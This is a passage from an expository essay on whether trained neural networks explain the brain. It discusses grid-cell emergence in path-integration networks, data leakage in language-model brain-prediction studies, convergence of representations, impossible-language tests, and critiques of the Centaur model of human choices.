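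These early networks did not match the brain very well. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square rather than triangular. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that the units in Banino's network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. They obtained regular triangular lattices by forbidding negative activity and training the network to output the activity of simulated place cells with firing fields of a particular shape.

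### Retraining the networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks. They varied the type of network, the training method, the random starting weights and the form of the target output, among other things. Most networks learned the task, with an average error below 10 centimeters in an arena 2.2 meters wide. Few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted if just one unit passed the threshold and the researchers had concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before.

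The form of the target output mattered most:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates (*x* and *y*, or distance and direction) | No |
| Place cells with a simple bump of activity (Gaussian) | No |
| Place cells with a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition (difference of Gaussians) | Rarely |
| A similar shape with the bump and ring in a particular balance (difference of softmaxes) | Often, if the width was right |

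The last target did not make the networks better at path integration. It also made all the simulated place cells alike, whereas real place cells have firing fields of different sizes and often fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells this variety, the networks still tracked position well, but the grid-like units disappeared. Even the networks that developed grids almost always had only one module.

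### How the target produces a lattice

Any pattern of activity across the floor is a sum of waves. Suppose the target is a bump of width *σ* minus a bump *s* times as wide. A wave of frequency *k* then contributes with strength

*F*(*k*) = *A* exp(−*σ*²*k*²/2) − *B* exp(−*s*²*σ*²*k*²/2)

where *A* and *B* are the total sizes of the two bumps, meaning their heights added up over the floor. With a single bump (*B* = 0), *F* is largest at *k* = 0, which is a constant level of activity, not a wave. If the bumps have equal totals, the constant part cancels. For *s* = 2, the strongest wave then repeats about every 6.5*σ*. The researcher's choice of *σ* therefore sets the spacing of the lattice.

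If the bumps have equal heights instead, the wider one has four times the total (*B* = 4*A*), and the constant part is again by far the strongest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers had described this equal-height target, but their code used softmaxes, which make the totals equal. When Schaeffer's group trained networks on the target as described, no grids appeared.

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why the pattern is triangular. A unit that helps reproduce the target as efficiently as possible should combine the strongest waves. These all have the same wavelength but can run in any direction, so many combinations work equally well. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice with values from −2 to 2, while three waves running 120 degrees apart make a triangular lattice with values from −1.5 to 3. The triangular lattice goes less far below zero, so a rule against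 negative activity favors it.

This argument does not involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues trained a simple network on the same kind of target, and it also developed triangular lattices, although it does no path integration. The theory therefore explains the networks well, but it undermines the claim that path integration produces the lattice.

### Accommodation through design choices

The grid-like units may not be a novel prediction, even though nobody trained the networks on recordings of grid cells. The researchers knew what grid cells look like, and they could change the target and other settings until similar patterns appeared. The lattice could then shape the model through their choices without being in the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti worry about what training selects, and here researchers may also have chosen the training setup for its results.

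Suppose that path integration has nothing to do with lattices, but one setting in a thousand produces them anyway. A researcher who chooses one setting in advance then has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a lattice, so finding one would be strong evidence that the task matters. A researcher who tries 3,000 settings has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one lattice even though the task is irrelevant, so finding one barely supports the explanation. Nobody has shown that any group searched this way, and it was the critics who ran the thousands of settings in the retraining study. But the result is weaker evidence if researchers chose their settings based on what those settings produced.

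The small share of networks with grids has limited significance because it depends on which settings the critics chose to include. Training ten times as many networks with Gaussian targets would have lowered the share further without revealing anything about the brain. The more informative result is that the grids appeared or disappeared depending on a choice that made no difference to how well the networks tracked position.

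Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that these networks would almost certainly not have led anyone to predict grid cells before their discovery. Older, hand-designed models did better. Dorrell and Whittington point out that Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton proposed a model with lattice firing before anyone had found grid cells, although their lattice was square. Later models of this family predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship in different environments, and experiments confirmed this.

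### The reply from Sorscher and colleagues

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group treated the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning. The group answered that its theory had already explained when grids should and should not appear.

This is partly convincing. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) presented a version of the theory three years before the retraining study, so the theory was not invented to answer the critics. The theory also explains why broad place-cell targets give square lattices. If a theory implies that only certain targets will produce grids, the failure of other targets counts in its favor.

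The theory is less reliable at predicting which networks will succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with differences of Gaussians inside the range where it predicts lattices. Only one had better grid scores than the softmax target produced, and two others with the same settings but different random starts did poorly. The reply reported stable results for target widths from 11 to 13 centimeters, but Schaeffer and colleagues tested 8 to 20 centimeters and found that grids often disappeared.

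The reply also included a network that developed square lattices when trained on plain Gaussian targets. The critics traced the lattices to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, and to the choice of learning rate and optimizer. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared and the network tracked position just as well.

A more serious problem is that a setting can be principled in a theory of networks without being true of the brain. Dorrell and Whittington do not think fine-tuning rules out the theory, since the brain could use the right settings. They are more concerned about the shape of the target, because real place cells fit a simple bump better than a bump with an inhibitory ring. Unless someone finds place cells with such rings, the theory explains grid cells using place cells that do not seem to exist.

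Sorscher and colleagues also report that, as a simulated animal moves, their trained network's activity stays close to a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, as the activity of real grid cells does. Nobody built the torus into the network, but this similarity adds little evidence, because any group of cells whose firing patterns are shifted copies of one lattice will produce a torus.

Networks with the special target also predicted neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice's neurons did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity varied in more independent ways tended to predict better, and other groups found the same in vision and hearing. The relationship is only a correlation, but it fits the worry about flexible maps, so high brain predictivity does not settle the dispute.

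### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration explains a different feature of grid cells, the alignment of their lattices within a module. Models that only have to encode position efficiently can produce triangular lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration makes the lattices line up as shifted copies of one another, as they do in the brain.

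They also calculated which code is best under different requirements when neurons are scarce. One scoring rule keeps rewarding a code for making already distinct positions even more distinct, and the other stops once two positions are easy to tell apart:

| | Keeps rewarding separation | Stops when positions are distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Path integration not required | Place cells with one field | Cells with several scattered fields |
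| Path integration required | One grid module | Several grid modules |

With enough neurons, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. So path integration favors grid cells only when neurons are scarce and their activity is limited. This conclusion is more modest than the claims of 2018 and much better supported. Schaeffer and colleagues reached a similar position when they built a network that developed several grid-cell modules without any place-cell target. They trained it to path-integrate and to keep the codes for different places well separated. But the network also needed several added constraints, which may again have been chosen because they produce grid cells.

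### Grid-like units that do not do the work

Even a network that develops grids may not use them for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies in which trained networks could still track position without their grid-like units. Units active in parallel bands seemed to track it instead. In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the bands track movement along separate directions and that the network then combines them into a lattice.

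Chu and colleagues take this as evidence against the usual view that the brain adds up movements mainly in grid cells. But some brain cells respond both to a lattice of locations and to a direction of movement, and their measured connections are shifted in the way needed to move activity from one grid cell to the next. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and the standard trained networks probably use different mechanisms. If so, a network's grid-like units can match the brain's neurons one by one and still play a different role.

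### A network without place-cell targets

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, removed the disputed target. They trained a recurrent network to predict an animal's next sensations from its movements and incomplete, noisy sensory input. Each unit could either excite other units or inhibit them, but not both, as is true of most real neurons. Of 2,048 units, 307 became place-like and 58 became grid-like.

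This answers the objection about unrealistic place cells. Wang and colleagues also report that both kinds of unit coexist across 1,000 training configurations, though grid-like patterns did not appear when they hid too much of the sensory input. For this test they lowered the grid score threshold from 0.3 to 0.1, which in the main network raised the number of grid-like units from 58 to 542. Without the rule about excitation and inhibition, the number at the 0.3 threshold fell to 3, and with adjustable baseline activity it fell to zero. The rule comes from biology, but Wang and colleagues settled on these ingredients after a simpler combination of earlier models had failed to produce grids.

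Grid-like units still appeared when the network received no information about its own movement. Wang and colleagues point out that the network could infer its movement from changes in its sensory input, so it may still have been doing something like path integration. Even so, the result suggests that grids can emerge without an explicit path-integration task, and the retraining study showed that such a task is not enough to produce them.

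### What would settle the dispute

Another network with grid-like units would add little, because researchers now know many ways to get them. A network would be more convincing if researchers fixed its settings from brain measurements, without adjusting them to get grids, and it then produced the features that existing models miss. According to Dorrell and Whittington, no model of this kind yet produces triangular lattices, shifted copies, several modules and the direction-sensitive cells together. Researchers could then silence the grid-like units to see whether the network loses track of its position, as mice with disrupted grid cells tend to.

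Experimenters already know that grid patterns break up in a hairpin maze, an arena divided into narrow connected corridors. Wang and colleagues' network predicts that place cells will keep firing there in the same locations as in the open arena, which nobody has yet recorded. If recordings confirm this, it will be a novel prediction in the full sense. But it would support their account of sensory prediction more than the original claim about path integration, because their network develops grids with or without a movement signal.

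Nearly all theories that derive grid cells from the demands of path integration predict that the cells' firing fields should also form a regular lattice when an animal moves through three-dimensional space. Recordings from flying bats and climbing rats instead show irregularly scattered fields. The need for path integration may therefore explain grid cells only on flat ground, or the theories may leave out something about how the brain performs path integration.

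## Language models as models of human language

Experimenters can disrupt a mouse's grid cells to find out what the cells do. No other animal has human language, so researchers who study how people understand it have fewer options. One is to compare people with language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next word of a text. Current models use language fluently, but it is much less clear what their fluency explains about people.

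### A near-perfect score in 2021

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with recordings from the brain's language network, a group of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond strongly and selectively to language. They used three data sets, from people reading short passages in a brain scanner, people reading single sentences while implanted electrodes recorded their brain activity, and people listening to stories in a scanner. As in the studies of vision, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a model's unit activities to part of each data set and tested it on the rest.

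The best model overall was GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It reached nearly 100 percent of the noise ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and 32 percent for the stories. Earlier models had captured at most 30 to 50 percent of the predictable activity. But the ceilings were low. For the passages, the most reliable of the three data sets, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.82 for one set of recordings from monkeys' IT neurons. Even a model that reached the ceiling for the passages would therefore predict only about a tenth of the variation in that data set (0.32² = 0.10).

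Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Models' skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with how well they predicted brain activity. Even before any training, GPT2-XL scored about 51 percent on average. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer design might make a network somewhat brain-like from the start.

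### What simpler features can predict

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the same recordings and traced much of this success to how Schrimpf and colleagues had randomly assigned samples to fitting and testing sets. Sentences from one passage could therefore end up in both. Brain recordings change slowly, so if the fitting data include the second and fourth sentences of a passage, one can guess the response to the third from its neighbors without knowing its content.

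To measure this leak, the researchers built a baseline model that contained no information about the text. It gave each sentence a list of numbers similar to those of its neighbors and unrelated to those of any other passage. In a larger reanalysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) report that this baseline did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three data sets. It accounted for over 80 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 50 percent in the sentences, and nearly all in the stories.

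The remedy is to keep each passage or story whole, so that all of it goes into either fitting or testing. The baseline then scores zero, and GPT2-XL scores lower than before but still above zero. To find out what GPT2-XL was still picking up, the researchers calculated how much of its success simpler features could account for:

share = 1 − (*R*²<sub>both</sub> − *R*²<sub>simple</sub>) / *R*²<sub>GPT</sub>

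Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 4 percent of the variation in the recordings, the simple features 3.5 percent, and the two together 4.2 percent. GPT2-XL then adds only 0.7 points to the simple features, which account for 1 − 0.7/4, or about 82 percent, of its success. Feghhi and colleagues added features one kind at a time for the two experiments with passages:

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's success, first experiment (%) | Second experiment (%) |
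|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| + word vectors | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| + word senses (a computer mouse or an animal) | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| + sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

A word vector is a list of numbers for a word that stays the same in every sentence, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. For the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence alone could account for about 82 percent of GPT2-XL's success.

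The untrained network's predictive success also has a simple explanation. GPT2-XL adds a list of numbers to each word to mark its position, and even when those numbers are random, sentences at the same place in different passages produce similar activity in the network. Adding up the activity over a sentence's words also produces totals that grow with the sentence's length. Sentence position and length accounted for over 98 percent of what the untrained network predicted, so its score is not evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

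The correlation with next-word prediction was also no longer significant once Hadidi and colleagues kept passages whole and compared only networks that take context into account.

These results do not show that the language network only tracks position. In the electrode recordings, activity rises through a sentence, which the researchers who collected them attributed to the construction of meaning. Position would predict that rise whatever its cause. Large models were also at a disadvantage, because GPT2-XL has 1,600 units per layer and the smaller passage experiment had only 243 sentences to fit them to. But the burden of proof is on anyone who cites a high score as evidence of a deeper similarity, and a few crude features score nearly as well on these data sets.

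The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who reviewed a draft of the larger reanalysis in *Open reviews* (2025), called the criticism "unequivocally correct" but worried that people would apply it to the whole field, although most other studies had divided their data properly. The three data sets were small and unusual, and a study with about 100 people had also found that better next-word predictors match the brain better. Hadidi and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusions to the three data sets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had divided its data at random.

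Language models do seem to predict some brain activity for reasons related to language, but researchers disagree about those reasons. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes an alternative to the idea that the brain also predicts the next word. Learning to predict words may lead a network to discover features that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may need the same features for other reasons. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But how surprising each word was did not explain why some of the models' layers predicted this activity better than others, which counts against next-word prediction as the main reason for the match.

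### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, ran a test whose results sentence length and position cannot explain. They scanned five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences and fitted a map from GPT2-XL's activity to the average response of the language network. They then ran about 1.8 million other sentences through the model and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. Three new people read these, mixed in with the original 1,000.

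Sentences chosen to drive the network, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", raised its response by 86 percent compared with the original sentences. Sentences chosen to suppress it, such as "We were sitting on the couch", lowered the response by 98 percent. When four more people read the sentences grouped by kind, the increase was 13 percent and the decrease was 57 percent. Predicted and measured responses to individual sentences had a correlation of 0.43. The researchers estimate that differences between people would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.62.

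The map worked on new sentences and new people, which is good evidence that it captured something about how the network responds to language. Much of what it captured seems to be how unusual a sentence is, since the network responded more strongly to sentences that were improbable, ungrammatical or implausible. The map also had limits as a way to control the network's response. When a program altered random sentences to minimize the predicted response, the results often read like lists of words, and the real response did not fall.

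The map also predicts only one number per sentence, the strength of the network's response, which doesn't show how the network works out what the sentence means. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) tries to learn more by turning a fitted map into a verbal hypothesis about what a single brain region responds to. A language model then writes new text to test the hypothesis on people in a scanner. But different maps could lead to different, equally valid explanations, so underdetermination also arises for individual regions.

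### Each best predictor gave way to another

The best predictors of brain activity during language processing have changed quickly. Word vectors gave way to recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, and then to transformers, which can draw on all the earlier words directly. An anti-realist can treat this as a short version of Laudan's list, because anyone who took the best model of each period as the best account of how the brain represents language would soon have had to give that account up.

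The claim that transformers are especially brain-like did not last long. Hadidi and colleagues tested RWKV, a recent family of recurrent networks, and found that transformers did not consistently predict the brain recordings better. Recurrent networks, the older kind of design, had caught up, which the theories of phlogiston and the ether did not do. A network may predict less well only because it is too small or poorly trained, so its weaker predictions do not show that its design is wrong about the brain.

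Realists can also say that none of these models was successful enough to be a fair test of the no-miracles argument. The early models left at least half of the predictable activity unexplained, and the near-perfect scores of 2021 depended partly on leaked data.

A selective realist can go further and point to word vectors as the part that survived. Together with sentence length and position, they account for most of what GPT2-XL predicts in the passages, and a transformer starts by turning each word into a vector. It seems reasonable to believe that the language network's activity depends on what the individual words mean, and to stay neutral about recurrent networks and transformers. The evidence for this belief is weaker than it looks, because sentence length and position alone accounted for about 55 percent of what the word vectors explained. Context probably matters too, since models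 that use it consistently predict better than word vectors.

### Do different networks converge?

Structural realists would look for a structure that all the successful networks share. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the internal representations of neural networks become more alike as the networks improve, even when some learn from text and others from pictures, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal world.

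As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether two networks treat the same items as similar. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, one could list the ten photographs that an image network treats as most similar to a photograph of a lighthouse, and the ten captions that a language model treats as most similar to the lighthouse's caption. If the two networks had nothing in common, the lists would share about 0.1 items on average (10 × 10/1,000), so sharing three would be far more than chance.

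Two networks can easily differ in which items are neighbors, so Newman's objection, that any large enough collection of things has any structure one likes, does not apply here.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when their agreement does not. After a correction for this, networks still agree about which items are close neighbors, but much of their apparent agreement about the overall arrangement disappears. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly describes what converges as "structure over geometry". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are converging to.

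Different people's brains may have more in common than different neural networks do. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looked for a rotation that turns one person's brain responses to pictures into another's, without using pictures that both had seen. This is a strict test because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, and the study reports finding a shared geometry. However, people have similar brains and lives, so their agreement does not show that a neural network would develop the same geometry.

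Networks might agree because they have converged on what people find worth describing, rather than on reality. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and image networks learn from photographs that people chose to take. Rival theories can also agree for reasons other than being true, as the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho did about where the planets appear in the sky.

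If brains and networks were approaching the same model of reality, better networks should match brains better. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* provides some support for this in language, but in vision the improvement has stopped. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes language models that researchers deliberately trained to predict brain activity badly while still modeling language well. If that is possible, a network can predict words well without representing language as the brain does.

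### How language could be learned

We might learn something about people from language models even if the models work quite differently from people. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that these models can serve as how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen but not necessarily how it does.

They draw a comparison with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbors of its own kind (less than a third, for example). The two kinds ended up in separate neighborhoods. This result doesn't show why a particular city is segregated, but it gives a reason to doubt that segregation requires strong prejudice.

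Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky make claims of this kind about necessity. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the sample of language children hear is too small and imperfect for them to work out the grammar unless they are born with strong constraints on what grammars are possible. A language model that learned the grammar from a similar sample without such constraints would be a counterexample to this claim, even if it worked differently from a child.

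The evidence so far is mixed. English speakers accept "Who do you think left?" but not "Who do you think that left?", although few people could say why. Suzuki and Sugawara cite a 2025 study by Ziv and colleagues in which many models did badly on this and similar patterns. In another 2025 study, by Johnsen, models did well overall on some other constructions that linguists discuss.

A model that explains how people process language would also have to meet something like Cao and Yamins's standard, by predicting behavior and mapping onto the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara think current models fall short. For instance, people slow down sharply at the last word of "The horse raced past the barn fell", and models systematically underestimate how hard such sentences are. What a good mapping would look like is also unclear, because nobody has established stages of language processing comparable to V1,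 V4 and IT in vision.

Suzuki and Sugawara treat how-possibly and how-actually explanations as the ends of a continuum. This is useful for comparing research projects, but getting better at language does not by itself move a model toward the how-actually end. A more fluent model better demonstrates that its method works, and only evidence about people can show that they use the same method.

### Training on as much language as a child hears

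A language model can be a counterexample to the poverty of the stimulus argument only if its training data is about as limited as the language a child hears. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while large language models typically train on thousands, and sometimes hundreds of thousands, of times more. A commercial model's fluency is therefore weak evidence about whether a child could learn grammar without innate constraints.

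The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits training data to 100 million words or fewer. Some entries matched much larger models, such as Llama 2, on tests of grammar and understanding. But many of the best entries went through their data hundreds or thousands of times, and a thousand passes through 100 million words is 100 billion words of training.

Language models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million words suggest that this much text contains enough information to learn a good deal of grammar, since repetition adds no new sentences. They do not show that a child could extract that information by hearing most of the sentences only once.

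Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, reported that models trained on about as much language as a child encounters also predict brain activity well. Hadidi and colleagues reply that this study split its passages at random too. On data split this way, their baseline, which was trained on no text, matched GPT2-XL, so the 2024 result is not evidence that the models learn as children do.

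### Impossible languages

Some linguists think that people could not naturally acquire certain languages, such as one that negates a sentence by inserting a word after its third word. In all known human languages, grammatical rules depend on phrases instead of word counts. If language models learn these "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, they lack whatever makes such languages harder for people to learn.

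Researchers usually test this by training copies of a network on a real language and on altered versions of it, then comparing their perplexity. If the network gives the *N* words of a test text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

A perplexity of 20 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. By this measure, a language is easier for a network to learn if the network reaches a low perplexity sooner.

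*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) cites several studies in which models learned real languages more efficiently than impossible ones, including a 2024 study of English by the same group. It proposes using such models to find out which biases in a learner would favor human languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to more languages. GPT-2 usually did better on a real language than on altered versions of it, but across languages the real ones did not stand out as a group. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that models learned real and impossible languages equally well, and sometimes favored the impossible ones.

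*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that language models fail as models of human language because they often find it easy to learn unnatural languages that follow rules. Models do struggle with randomly shuffled words, but that result is less informative because such text has little structure for any learner to find.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence about both networks and people has weaknesses. Perplexity depends on how predictable a language is as well as on how well the network has learned it, which makes comparisons between languages hard to interpret. Raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical, so the evidence about people comes from short artificial-language experiments on participants who already speak a real language, and from the absence of impossible languages' rules in known languages.

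If the critics are right about the models, the how-possibly explanation still partly holds, because a learner with no special bias toward human grammar could learn English from enough text. But this would not explain why every human language has rules based on phrases, one of the facts that innate constraints were supposed to explain.

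## Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices

Most language models that researchers compare with people have learned only from text. Marcel Binz and colleagues took a language model and trained it further on the results of psychology experiments, so that it would predict what people choose. Their model, Centaur, predicts choices better than nearly all the models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Critics doubt that it reveals anything about how people think.

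### Training on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gathered data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In many of the experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs. The researchers rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions followed by each choice and its result, so that a language model can predict the next choice the way it predicts the next word. They named the collection Psych-101.

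Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, and left its 70 billion weights unchanged. Where a layer multiplies its input **X** by a table of weights **W**, they added a small correction:

**Y** = **XW** + *α***XL**<sub>1</sub>**L**<sub>2</sub>

Here *α* sets the size of the correction, and **L**<sub>1</sub> and **L**<sub>2</sub> are long, thin tables. If **W** has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. **L**<sub>1</sub> then has 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and **L**<sub>2</sub> has 8 rows and 8,000 columns, so together they contain only 128,000. Training adjusted only these corrections, which add about 100 million numbers, or 0.15 percent, to the model. The training error included only the people's choices, not the rest of the text.

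### Scoring the predictions

Binz and colleagues scored each model by its negative log-likelihood. For each choice, this is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Suppose a model gives the left slot machine a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. It scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the person picks the left one and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if they pick the right. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives both options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so a model does best when its probabilities match how often people choose each option.

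Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on the 10 percent of participants whose data they had held out of training. It beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments they compared. Its average score of 0.44 means it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 0.64 (*e*<sup>−0.44</sup>), compared with 0.57 for the specialized models.

They then tried experiments that were not in Psych-101:

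| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new cover story was for the two-step task. In the usual version, people choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then choose an alien who may give them treasure. In the new version, they traveled by magic carpet. For the new structure, Binz and colleagues used a slot-machine task with three options. Psych-101 has no three-option versions of this task, but it has versions with two options and with more than three, so the change was modest. The logical reasoning problems came from a law school admission test, and Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept such problems out of the training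 data. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment that it had not trained on.

The specialized models were at a disadvantage because each used a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier choices in the session. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists normally fit such models to each individual. In the tests with new experiments, the specialized models also had to use parameters fitted to the most similar old experiment. With three options, this left the specialized model barely better than guessing, which would score ln 3 = 1.10.

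### Centaur and brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices had made the model's internal activity more like the brain's. They fitted linear maps from the activity of Centaur and Llama to the activity of each brain region in scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur predicted the scans better than Llama did at every layer they compared.

As with image-recognition networks, the better match may show only that the model and the brain carry some of the same information, in this case about options and rewards.

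The second test used brain scans of people reading six-word sentences, which have little to do with the experiments in Psych-101. Here the training improved the correlation by only 0.007. The improvement was statistically significant when Binz and colleagues combined all the layers, but not for any single layer.

### A more modest claim

The 2024 preprint of Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Centaur* called the model "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition". The phrase goes back to the psychologist Allen Newell, who argued that psychology had too many theories for separate tasks and needed a single theory covering all the tasks. The preprint also said Centaur was the first model to meet most of Newell's criteria for such a theory.

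The version published in *Nature* in 2025 no longer called Centaur a candidate for a unified model. It described Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate behavior, and said the next step should be to turn it into a unified theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, note that Binz and colleagues tempered the claim, but do not think this solves the problem.

Some outside experts were impressed. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times that no earlier model could do all these tasks just as a human subject does (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*).

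### Predicting choices without the instructions

Several critics tested whether Centaur relies on the same information people do. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the task instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the specialized models. But Centaur might have inferred the task from the remaining text.

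Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore went further. They took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.
- They removed everything except the list of keys the person had pressed.

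Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced. It beat them on two when given only the list of keys. It did best with the original text in every case, so it uses the rest of the text to some extent. But Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

The instruction to answer "J" is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Centaur is trained to predict a person's choices, and the record showed someone who was not pressing "J" every time. A human reader asked to guess that person's next choice would also ignore the instruction.

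The list of keys is a better test, because it contains nothing about the options or the rewards. Suppose someone presses the same key as last time on 80 percent of trials. A model that knows only this will score

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

on average, which is better than the specialized models' average of 0.56 across experiments. Such habits are real facts about people, and a complete theory should include them. But most of these experiments were meant to study something else, such as how people learn from rewards, and a model can score well without capturing that.

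### Letting Centaur make its own choices

When Centaur predicts a choice, its input normally includes the person's choices on all the earlier trials. Giving it its own earlier choices instead is a harder test. Namazova and colleagues explain why with a task in which one of two slot machines pays off more often, until the machines swap halfway through. A model that just predicts the same choice as last time will be right about most people on nearly every trial, because people rarely switch. But if it is given its own earlier choices, it may never switch from the first machine, even after the swap.

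Binz and colleagues had run this kind of test on three tasks and reported good results. In one, the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and have either one or six choices left. With six left, they try the less familiar machine more often because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored uncertain options to a similar degree.

Namazova and colleagues got different results on the same task. In their simulations, the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur as it affects people, and Centaur did not improve over the six choices as people do. They measured exploration differently, which may account for some of the disagreement.

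They also tried the task in which the machines swap. Centaur adapted less than plain Llama, and in some runs it never switched, although it had predicted the choices in the test data better than Llama. Those choices came from a simple learning model instead of people. The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. People have to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more mistakes than people do, and a specialized model both predicted people's choices better and behaved more like them.

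### Human limits

People forget things and take time to respond, but nothing in Centaur's design imposes these limits. Jeffrey Bowers, who had also criticized image-recognition networks as models of vision, tested this with colleagues, and O'Grady (2025) reported their objections in *Science*. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could match.

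Bowers and colleagues' *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that Centaur behaves implausibly because it lacks even the most basic constraints of human cognition. Language models in general share Centaur's memory problem. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that these models remember earlier words in a text almost perfectly, which is useful in most applications but a defect in a model of human readers.

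More training data could probably fix these errors. If Psych-101 included enough experiments on remembering digits, Centaur would presumably learn to make mistakes after about seven digits. But it would have learned the limit from examples, whereas a theory of short-term memory should explain why there is a limit and how it changes when, for instance, someone has to do two things at once.

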